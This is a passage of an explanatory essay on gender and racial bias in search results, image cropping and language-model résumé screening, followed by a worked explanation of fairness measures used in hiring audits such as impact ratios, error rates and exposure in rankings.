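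Their experiment gives better evidence about the effect on viewers. American participants saw image results for jobs that few of them would know, such as "peruker", an old word for wigmaker. One group saw about nine men for every woman, as in the results from the less equal countries, and another saw a roughly even mix. The second group was more likely to choose a woman for the job, according to New York University's summary, *Gender bias in search algorithms has effect on users, new study finds* (2022). But hardly anyone has a settled idea of who makes wigs, so participants had few existing beliefs to limit the pictures' influence. A recruiter hiring a payroll manager already has beliefs about who does that job, and would probably respond more like the people in Kay's experiment, whose estimates moved only slightly.

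Photographs may stereotype more than text because a writer can mention "the surgeon" without giving a gender, while a photograph of a surgeon usually reveals one. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues tested this in *Online images amplify gender bias* (*Nature*, 2024). They examined 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and in billions of words of online text. Gender associations were stronger in the images, and women were more underrepresented there than in the text or in US census figures. In an experiment with 450 people, those who looked up occupations through images then held more stereotyped beliefs than those who looked up written descriptions.

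*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), a second *Nature* paper by Guilbeault and colleagues, found that women looked younger than men across occupations in about 1.4 million images and videos, although census data showed no systematic age difference between working women and men. The distortion was greatest in jobs with high status and pay. A results page could therefore show the right number of women executives and still make them all look junior. The researchers also had ChatGPT write and rate résumés. It made women younger and less experienced than men, and it gave older men's applications better ratings.

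### Arrest records and cropped photographs

The advertisements on a results page can also misrepresent individual people. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement implying that she had an arrest record, which she didn't. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she then searched for more than 2,000 real people's names on two websites that carried Google's advertisements. On one of them, first names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest in 81 to 86 percent of searches, compared with 23 to 29 percent for names given mostly to white babies, such as Jill and Emma. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company behind them held an arrest record for the name.

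Sweeney couldn't establish the cause. The advertiser said it had supplied the same ad texts for each surname, regardless of first name. Google explained that when an advertiser supplies several texts, its system learns which one attracts the most clicks and shows it more often. People searching for Black-sounding names may therefore have clicked more on ads containing the word "arrested", which would have led the system to show those ads more often to everyone else who searched for such names. An employer who looked up an applicant would have seen the resulting ad beside the applicant's name. Kay and colleagues cite the study among findings that raised questions about how such results affect people.

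When a photograph was too tall for Twitter's timeline, software trained on records of where people look predicted the most eye-catching point and cropped the picture around it. In 2020 users posted examples in which it kept a white face and cut out a Black one. Three of the company's researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, tested the complaint in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) by joining pictures of people from different groups and recording whom the software kept. Twitter reported differences from an even split of 8 percent in favour of women over men and 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people. It found no sign that the software cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces, as had also been alleged.

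These gaps were smaller than the viral examples suggested, but the software's design amplified them. It cropped around the highest-scoring point, so a face that scored slightly lower than its neighbour could be cut out entirely, as in the women's club example. Yee and colleagues also argued that no fairness statistic could fully capture the harm, because people had lost any say in how their own pictures appeared. In 2021 Twitter began showing standard photographs uncropped on phones, and concluded that people should decide how to crop the rest.

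### What should a results page match?

Calling a page of search results misleading assumes a standard it should meet. Kay and colleagues describe three possible standards and decline to choose between them. A page can exaggerate the stereotype, match the actual workforce, or show men and women equally.

Users seem to like the first option, even though it sounds indefensible. People in the 2015 study gave higher ratings to pages that showed more of the gender that dominated the job. When they picked one image for an imaginary business presentation, they tended to pick someone of that gender, and men and women chose similarly. A search engine that keeps adjusting its results to satisfy users could gradually come to exaggerate the gender imbalance in jobs without anyone intending it.

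Matching pictures to the workforce is less neutral than it seems, because somebody has to choose which workforce to match. American statistics are a natural choice for an American user but an odd one for a user in Iceland. A short page also can't represent a small minority accurately. If women make up 3 percent of a trade, a page of 20 pictures has to show either no women or at least one, which is already 5 percent. Showing equal numbers of men and women avoids both problems but gives a false picture of who does the job now. The same page can also show too many women by one standard and too few by the other. If women hold 30 percent of the seats in a parliament and appear in 35 percent of the pictures of its members, they are overrepresented compared with their share of seats and underrepresented compared with parity.

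One way to judge an output is by what a user would reasonably take it to mean. A search for "person" isn't about any workforce, and about half of all people are women, so a page of mostly men is wrong whether the standard is reality or parity. The arrest advertisements implied that a named individual might have an arrest record, which arrest rates in that person's racial group cannot justify. Two people in the same photograph have an equal claim to stay in it. Occupation searches are harder to judge because some users want to know who does the job, while others want to know what it looks like or whether they could do it. For the latter users, getting the proportions right may matter less than replacing the caricatures with ordinary pictures of women at work. Kay and colleagues list this as a separate adjustment, and a search engine could make it under any of the three standards.

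A score for stereotyping means little unless the tester has decided what output is acceptable. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. All 12 had rejected publicly available tests because the tests didn't fit the systems they were evaluating. One complained that a test gives you a number but no way to answer "when will this number become problematic?"

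### One résumé, twelve applicants

Candidate write-ups can be judged by a clearer standard. If two applications contain the same work history, the model should describe them the same way, apart from the random variation it shows when it answers the same question twice. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, using 2,484 anonymised résumés from 24 fields. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for a woman and one for a man in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Work history, education and skills were the same in all twelve.

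Besides the name, the versions differed in title (such as "Mrs." or "Mr."), pronouns, and a few phrases about memberships and background that suited the group. The researchers also added gendered descriptions. A woman might be an "empathetic" professional and a "people manager" whose colleagues found her caring and supportive, while a man with the same career might be "decisive", a "technical lead" whose colleagues found him assertive and analytical.

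GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each received every version. All five were old by the time the study appeared in November 2026, and OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. Each model was instructed to act first as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure, and then as a senior human-resources (HR) expert with fairness training. In each role, the model estimated a salary three times under different instructions, listed ten suitable jobs, and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences. The design called for 1,490,400 requests.

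When the researchers told the models to use the whole profile, all five gave men a higher average salary estimate in both roles. The gap was between $756 and $2,715 a year, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the women's average. It favoured men within all six groups and persisted across 48 ways of analysing the data. Telling the models to judge by the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. However, the models could still see the rest of the résumé, and the instruction may have encouraged them to draw inferences from the name, so the name-only results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

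Because the names and descriptions changed together, the main experiment can't show which of them changed the salary estimates. The researchers took 300 of the résumés and made crossed versions for Black and White applicants, giving a man the woman's descriptions and a woman the man's, and ran them on the four models still available. For résumés with answers to all four versions, the total difference is the sum of two effects, that of the name, title and pronouns and that of the descriptions. The table gives each as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

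| Model | Role | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HR expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | HR expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
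| Llama | HR expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | HR expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the total. These shares are rough because there were only 300 résumés. Still, the headline range of 0.98 to 2.82 percent overstates the effect of a man's name alone in most of these tests, and there is no good evidence that the name had any effect for GPT-4o-mini.

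Whether the rest counts as gender bias depends on the phrase. The men's leadership phrases included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and an employer has a legitimate reason to pay more for either than for the women's phrase "team lead". An employer learns much less about what a person can do from the word "decisive". If women's referees choose words like "caring" more often, those words are a proxy for gender, as the verbs in Amazon's training data were. The experiment measures how much the models would penalise such wording, but not how often it appears in real women's résumés.

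Gender differences in the written recommendations depended even more on the inserted words. Keita and colleagues counted adjectives with a psychological dictionary that sorts them into types such as warmth ("supportive") and agency ("assertive"). For every model in both roles, warmth words made up a larger share of the adjectives for women, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and agency words made up a larger share for men, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. But the résumés already described the women as warm and the men as assertive, so the models may have repeated that wording. The adjective "strong", which the researchers had put only into men's profiles, made up about two thirds of the agency words.

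The models mostly passed on stereotypes that the researchers had written into the profiles. To measure the gaps without this repetition, the researchers deleted the same words from both recommendations in each pair. Deleting only the words in each candidate's own profile would have removed "strong" from the men's recommendations but left it in the women's, producing a gap even for an unbiased model. In the recruiter role, the deletions reduced the warmth gap to between 0 and 1.26 points and the agency gap to between 0.01 and 0.53. DeepSeek kept 70 percent of its warmth gap, so repetition doesn't explain everything. In the crossed experiment, however, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect on warmth or agency words in only one of 16 tests, where the man's version got fewer agency words.

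The men's and women's job lists shared few exact titles, but that is weak evidence of steering. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini identical prompts twice for eight of the résumés, the two answers overlapped no more than the answers for a man and a woman did. A clearer sign of a stereotype was that the first suggestion was a managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men than for women, though the men's leadership phrases may explain that difference.

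The results for race were much less consistent. With the recruiter role and the whole-profile instruction, 19 of 30 salary comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, five for Mistral and none for Llama. The group phrases might also matter for reasons other than race. Only some groups' versions mentioned a language, and speaking Arabic or Spanish is a qualification for some jobs. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicants' backgrounds, the models identified White applicants as White in only 8 percent of answers, mostly because they replied that they couldn't tell. Differences between the Black and White versions could therefore partly reflect how clearly each version signalled race.

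### Summaries without the added adjectives

Two studies of résumé summaries come closer to isolating the effect of names. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) put names associated with Black women, Black men, White women and White men on otherwise identical résumés and had six models summarise them. They scored each summary for reading ease, reading time, positive tone, subjectivity and regard for the person. A separate check involving HR staff examined whether these scores reflected differences a recruiter would care about. For each measure and type of summary, the researchers then tested whether average scores differed statistically between the original and changed names.

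Changing the race suggested by the applicant's name made a difference for every model except Command-R, while changing the gender made almost none. The effect of race was largest for Mixtral, where almost 17 percent of the tests showed a difference. When the researchers also added clubs and awards that hinted at the applicant's background, the highest figure for race rose to about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for gender.

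These percentages are shares of tests, each of which compares averages over many summaries, so they don't show how many applicants would be disadvantaged. The paper's discussion misreads them when it says that, in the worst case, 20 percent of the remaining candidates would appear in a less preferable light. A tiny but steady difference in reading time could make a test significant without hurting any candidate, and a large difference could favour either group. The study is still good evidence that race cues changed some models' summaries more than gender cues did.

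Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked at individual candidates as well as averages. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 artificial résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names that signalled a combination of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers told the models to leave out sensitive attributes and use neutral pronouns, and the models almost always did, so a reader could seldom have guessed from a summary which name was on the résumé.

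On average, the summaries for the eight names differed in length by less than one word and in tone by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the factual sentences stayed accurate. The differences were in the fourth sentence, mostly in a minority of cases. For one chief executive's résumé, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". It wrote of "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" when the same résumé had a Black man's name. An automatic classifier scored the first version 0.08 for agency and the second 0.90, though many human readers would hardly notice the difference.

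A model's wording can also change when the name stays the same, so Nghiem and colleagues ran every request twice. The three models with downloadable weights produced large changes in wording more often when the name changed than when it stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no such difference. But in 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name caused a large change, repeating the request with the same name also caused one. In most of these cases, the name seems to have amplified an existing instability. An employer could find many of the unstable assessments by running each request twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

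The researchers then asked two models to score the candidates' fit from 1 to 10. When the models read the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, this pattern mostly disappeared, but individual scores became more erratic. When GPT-4o-mini scored summaries written by Gemma, the share of candidates whose score varied by two points or more across the eight names rose from 5.4 percent to 14.0 percent. Comparing group averages would have missed this problem because no group consistently gained or lost, but an applicant could still be rejected because of a name.

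That result depends on hiding most of the summary. When the judge read all four sentences, the share fell back to 5.9 percent, close to the figure for the résumé itself. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 6, only one of two versions of the same candidate would advance 4.4 percent of the time with the full summary, compared with 5.6 percent with the résumé. With Gemma as the judge, the full summary did slightly worse than the résumé. So a summary that keeps the facts next to the assessment isn't clearly worse than the résumé, except for the résumés whose fourth sentence varied most. Among those, 15.2 percent had a two-point spread with the full summary, about double the rate for the résumé. No human recruiters took part, and they may pay more or less attention to the facts than these judges did.

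The two summary studies agree more than they first appear to. In the second, swapping only the gender of a name was less likely to cause a large change than swapping its race, which fits the near-zero gender results in the first. In contrast, Keita and colleagues found that wording usually differed more between a man and a woman of the same group than between groups. The most likely reason is that only their résumés described men and women in different words.

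### From associations to decisions

A model's stereotypes would matter more to applicants if they predicted whom it rejects. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues looked for such a link in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (*PNAS*, 2025). Psychologists have long used word-sorting tasks to measure associations that people won't admit to, and Bai's team adapted the method for eight models trained to avoid prejudice. In one task, a model had to match each word in a list about careers and home with one of two names, such as a man's and a woman's. The models showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, although they did well on tests that asked about prejudice directly.

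Bai and colleagues then had the models make small decisions about two people, such as which to recommend for a supervisor's job and which for clerical work. Models with stronger associations tended to make more stereotyped choices. The bias appeared mainly when a model had to compare two people, and much less when it judged one person at a time. Keita and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model can pass an explicit test and still favour one of two candidates. But the models had to give the two candidates different answers with almost no information except their names, so they had little besides associations on which to base a choice.

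In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models both for associations and for decisions, in which the models assessed a full résumé against a written job description. To test associations, they asked each model to invent names for people in various occupations in India. Women's names made up at most 0.24 percent of the names for orthopaedic surgeons and at least 91 percent of those for obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames associated with India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes made up only 8 to 11 percent of the invented names on average, although these groups make up about 29 percent of the population by the census the researchers used.

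The same models then scored résumés from 0 to 100 for 14 jobs, including orthopaedic surgeon. Changing the surname from one caste category to another had no statistically significant effect overall. In another test, with 400 first names for men and women from five racial and ethnic groups, three of the four models again showed no significant difference between any two sets of names. These three had almost never portrayed an orthopaedic surgeon as a woman, yet they didn't detectably penalize women who applied for the job. Roy and colleagues caution that finding no significant differences doesn't prove the models are neutral. Individual pairs of names sometimes got very different scores for the same résumé, in both directions.

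The fourth model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, did treat some names differently, with significant differences in 29 comparisons. Nemotron never invented a woman's name for an orthopaedic surgeon, yet in one of these comparisons it gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 85 under South Asian women's names and 78 under Hispanic men's. Ethnicity also differed, so this doesn't show that being a woman helped, but the invented names would have been a poor guide to who scored higher.

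Roy's models scored applicants one at a time, a setup in which Bai would expect less bias. Their job descriptions also listed the required qualifications, so the models had plenty to judge besides a name. Keita's models also judged one applicant at a time, but they had to estimate a salary with no vacancy, employer or budget to base it on, and several responded to a man's name. The studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, it would make sense for an association to have the most influence when a model has to guess the most. Someone could test this by asking one model to score applicants and estimate their salaries from the same résumés, first with a detailed job description and then without one.

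## Which measurements show that a system treats groups unequally?

Auditors usually begin by comparing the rates at which groups advance. This is simple and doesn't require anyone to decide who deserved an interview, but it can flag a gap caused by chance or miss a real one. Auditors can also count a system's mistakes, estimate how much attention a ranking gives each group, or try to trace a gap to its source. These measures can give conflicting results for the same system, and in some cases the conflict is mathematically unavoidable.

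### Comparing selection rates

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software advances 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 20 and 15 percent. Researchers call the gap of 5 percentage points the statistical parity difference. The impact ratio divides one rate by the other:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate = 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75

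The software advanced 60 women. It would have advanced 80 if it had selected women at the same rate as men, so the women's rate was 0.75 times the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

The ratio takes no account of chance. Software that ignored gender completely would still rarely advance exactly the same share of men and women. A common check is the z-test, which divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

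z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the overall selection rate, 18 percent. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.5 percentage points, so z is about 2.0. If the software treated men and women alike, z would reach 1.96 in either direction only about one time in twenty. The gap is therefore barely statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level.

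| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 600 | 60 of 400 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 12 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 20,000 of 100,000 | 19,000 of 100,000 | 0.95 | 5.6 |

With a tenth of the applicants, the ratio stays at 0.75 but z falls to 0.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.875, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language models that make decisions, found a ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. In that comparison, the model selected 50.0 percent of candidates with names associated with White men and 64.6 percent with names associated with Black women, a ratio of 0.774. But the test used only 24 invented profiles, and the paper warns that the ratio can easily fall below 0.8 with so few. Tests like this one also need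 a different significance calculation, because they compare matched copies of the same application.

The last row has the opposite problem. Its ratio of 0.95 passes easily, yet the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and closing it would mean advancing another 1,000 women. The z value can't show whether a one-point gap matters, because with enough applicants almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

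The rule's official wording, in guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), allows for both situations. A gap that fails the rule may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A gap that passes may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Some researchers are stricter and require both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96, which would clear the software in the last row.

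When most people pass, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's can hide a large gap in rejections. If a screening questionnaire passes 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women, the ratio is 0.92, but women are five times as likely to be rejected. Gaps can also build up over several stages. If women's pass rate is 85 percent of men's at both the questionnaire and the résumé screen, each stage meets the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. A later stage can also hide an earlier gap. If a screen has a ratio of 0.70 and interviewers then favour women by 1.3 to 1, the overall ratio is 0.91, although the software has already rejected women whom the interviewers never met. The EEOC's guidelines normally call for examining the separate stages only if the overall result for a job shows adverse impact.

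Finally, the ratio covers only people who entered the process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the recruitment service run by Barcelona's city council and found no candidates aged 55 or over in the service's records, although people of that age made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. A group with no applicants has no selection rate. The ratio can also wrongly suggest bias. If an employer's campaign attracts many women who lack the required qualification, women's selection rate may fall even though the software treats qualified women as before.

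### When totals mislead

An employer or a vendor often uses one system to screen applicants for many jobs, and combining the results can create a gap that exists in none of the jobs. Suppose job A advances 25 percent of its 400 male and 100 female applicants, and job B advances 10 percent of its 200 male and 300 female applicants. Within each job, men and women advance at the same rate, so the impact ratio is 1. Combined, 120 of 600 men advance, or 20 percent, and 55 of 400 women, or 13.75 percent. The ratio is 0.69 and z is about 2.5. A larger sample wouldn't remove this gap, because it isn't due to chance. It arises because most of the women applied for job B, which has the lower rate, while most of the men applied for job A.

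Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and the usual example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Berkeley admitted about 44.3 percent of the men who applied and 34.6 percent of the women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.78. But departments made the decisions, and women had applied more often to the most selective ones. Women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments discussed in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022).

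The obvious remedy is to compare men and women who applied for the same thing. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) uses the Berkeley figures to illustrate one such measure, conditional demographic parity. It is met when selection rates are equal across groups among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately affect the decision, such as the department they chose.

Somebody still has to decide which explanations for a gap are legitimate. The original analysts of the Berkeley data thought that upbringing and education had pushed women towards crowded, badly funded fields with poor job prospects, so *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* argues that the outcome could be unfair even if every department was fair. Similarly, if job A's advertisement had reached mostly men, as Facebook's lumber advertisements did, the ratio of 1 within each job would be correct but would not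 show why so few women applied.

Adding jobs together can also hide a gap that exists in all of them:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job C | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Job D | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Total | 100 of 400 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 1.00 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men for both jobs, but most women applied for the job that is easier to get, so the overall selection rates for women and men are equal.

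Selection rates pooled across jobs can hide unequal treatment in individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions, screened by pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.80 threshold commonly used to flag adverse impact. But when the researchers analyzed each position separately, 10.62 percent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could look balanced overall.

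When researchers check hundreds of positions, a few will fail by chance even if the software is fair to everyone. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the positions by strength of evidence and sets a stricter threshold, so that on average no more than about 5 percent of the flagged positions should be false alarms. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6 percent. The researchers also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so their results don't cover most small vacancies.

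A total can hide differences between salary levels and age groups as well as between jobs. In the Barcelona records, men's and women's overall results were statistically indistinguishable, but Galdón-Clavell found a ratio of 0.786 for women in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55.

Auditors also need to check combinations of gender and race, because checking each alone can hide a gap. Suppose a system advances 20 percent each of 300 White men, 300 White women and 100 Black men, but only 13 percent of 100 Black women. Women advance at 18.25 percent, for a ratio of 0.91 against men. Black applicants advance at 16.5 percent, for a ratio of 0.83 against White applicants. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Black women against any of the other three groups is 0.65, which fails it. The record-keeping rules in the EEOC guidelines list sex and race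 separately and don't mention combinations of the two, so an employer could follow them and miss this gap.

Dividing people by both race and gender makes each group smaller, so differences between groups are harder to detect. Comparing the 100 Black women with the 300 White men gives a z of about 1.6, which is not statistically significant. An auditor can't safely conclude from this that the system is fair, but can combine several years of data, as the guidelines suggest when numbers are too small to be reliable.

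### Counting mistakes

A selection rate doesn't show whether the people who advanced were qualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is qualified. The software advances the 50 qualified men, but it scores women's résumés so inaccurately that it in effect picks 50 women at random. About 25 of those women will be qualified, so about half the qualified women are rejected. The impact ratio is still 1, because men and women advance at the same rate.

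To detect this, an auditor needs a label for each applicant saying whether he or she was qualified, and then compares the software's decisions with the labels. Four quantities matter for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of applicants who are qualified.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it advances.
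- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified.

Researchers have turned these measures into competing definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity requires the same FNR for every group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures it by subtracting one group's true positive rate (1 − FNR) from the other's. Error rate balance requires the same FNR and the same FPR. Predictive parity requires the same PPV, so that an employer can put equal trust in recommendations of candidates from every group.

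A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. Decisions based on a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. Suppose that, for men and women alike, a score of 60 means a 60 percent chance of being qualified and a score of 90 means a 90 percent chance, and that everyone with either score advances. If half the advancing men scored 90 and the rest scored 60, then 75 percent of the advancing men are qualified. If all the advancing women scored 60, then 60 percent of them are qualified.

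These definitions became controversial because of COMPAS, a program used in courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. The program's developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, because a single equation links the four quantities.

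The equation takes only a few steps to derive. In a group of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the software advances a share 1 − FNR of them:

qualified and advanced = pN × (1 − FNR)

Of all those who advance, a share PPV is qualified and a share 1 − PPV is not. So for every qualified person who advances, (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people advance too:

unqualified and advanced = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

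Dividing by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose an employer's records label 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women as qualified, and the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both:

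| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and advanced | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/700 = 0.086 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

An unqualified man is more than twice as likely to advance as an unqualified woman, and the impact ratio is 0.60. The employer could equalise the false positive rates by advancing another 80 unqualified women, but then only 63 percent of the women it advanced would be qualified, compared with 80 percent of the men. No adjustment can equalise both the error rates and the share of advanced candidates who are qualified, unless the groups have equal base rates or the software never advances an unqualified person, which makes the false positive rate zero for everyone.

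In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. If PPV and the false negative rate were equal for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Black defendants actually had a lower false negative rate, which widens the gap. Chouldechova also cites a related proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that when base rates differ and a score is calibrated, average scores can't match across groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

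Which error matters more depends on what the software decides. A false positive on COMPAS can mean a harsher sentence for someone who would not have reoffended. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified person an interview, while a false negative does applicants more serious harm by rejecting someone who is qualified. A hiring audit therefore has reason to put equal opportunity ahead of error rate balance, provided its labels can be trusted.

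### When the label is biased

Labels often come from the same people whose prejudice the audit is supposed to detect. In the last example, suppose 500 women were really qualified, but managers underrated women's work and recorded 200 of them as unqualified. The software advanced only 300 women, so it rejected at least 200 of the 500. It rejected as many as 260 if the 60 women it advanced despite an "unqualified" label really were unqualified. The actual false negative rate for women is therefore between 40 and 52 percent, but the audit reports 20 percent, the same as for men.

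The impact ratio of 0.60 would have alerted an auditor to a possible problem, because it is calculated without labels. But the ratio would have been the same if the labels had been right and fewer women had been qualified. When the ratio is low and error rates are equal, the auditor should therefore examine how the employer decided who was qualified.

A calibration test can favor the model that treats women worse. In the women's club example, the model with a gender field predicted exactly the rates at which the firm had hired men and equally qualified women. It is therefore perfectly calibrated against the firm's records, but it rejects every woman. The model without a gender field advances 600 women but fails the test, because it gave the same prediction to men and to women outside the club, although the firm had hired them at different rates.

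Pymetrics built its models by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role with results drawn at random from its database. The models therefore favored applicants who played like the people already employed. If the employer had turned away good candidates from some group, those candidates would be missing from the examples. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't say how well the scores predicted good work.

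Many employers can't calculate error rates such as the false negative rate, because they have no evidence of how the applicants they rejected would have performed. They can roughly estimate the positive predictive value (PPV) from the performance of the people they hired.

### Attention in a ranked list

A ranked list may have no cut-off, so its impact ratio depends on where the auditor sets one. Suppose men fill the first five places in a list of ten and women fill the last five. The impact ratio is 0 for reaching the top five and 1 for reaching the top ten. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* uses a ratio of this kind, applying the 0.8 threshold to how often a candidate stays in the top K places when the name changes. This makes sense if recruiters consider only the top K candidates.

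Exposure avoids a cut-off by giving each place a weight that stands for the attention it gets. A common formula, borrowed from the evaluation of search engines, is:

exposure = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank)

First place gets an exposure of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.50 and tenth place 0.29. In the list of ten, the men's exposure totals 2.95 and the women's 1.60, so women get 35 percent of the exposure with half the places. Alternating men and women, with a man first, would still give women only 44.5 percent. A single list can't always divide exposure equally. One solution is to randomize who comes first, so that exposure evens out over many searches.

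Tiny differences in score can produce large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine three men and three women applying for a software job. Their relevance, meaning the share of employers who would find each one suitable, runs from 0.80 down to 0.75 in steps of 0.01, with the men on top. The average man is 0.03 more relevant than the average woman, but by the formula his exposure is 0.71 and hers is 0.39, or 45 percent less. (The paper says 30 percent less, which is closer to the difference between the two numbers than to their ratio.)

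There are two main ways to judge such a list. The stricter one asks for equal average exposure for each group. The other, which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) sets out alongside it, asks for exposure in proportion to merit:

exposure of group 1 ÷ merit of group 1 = exposure of group 2 ÷ merit of group 2

If relevance is the measure of merit, women in the six-person example should get 96 percent as much exposure as men, because their relevance is 0.76 and the men's is 0.79. They get 55 percent as much, so the list fails this test too.

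The merit version has the same weakness as error rates, because somebody has to measure merit. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) points out that researchers often use relevance in place of "worthiness", which they leave undefined, and assume that relevance is unbiased. Singh and Joachims note that the whole 0.03 advantage could come from 3 percent of employers being prejudiced against women. The proportional rule would then preserve the effect of that prejudice, though much more mildly than sorting by score does.

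LinkedIn introduced another measure for its recruiter search, called skew, which compares a group's share of the top k places with its share of everyone on the list:

skew at k = log(share of top k ÷ share of whole list)

A skew of zero means a group is represented proportionally, and a negative skew means it has too few places. In the list of ten, women hold two of the first seven places, so their skew at seven is log(0.286/0.5), or −0.56 with natural logarithms. Unlike total exposure, skew shows where in the list a group is underrepresented.

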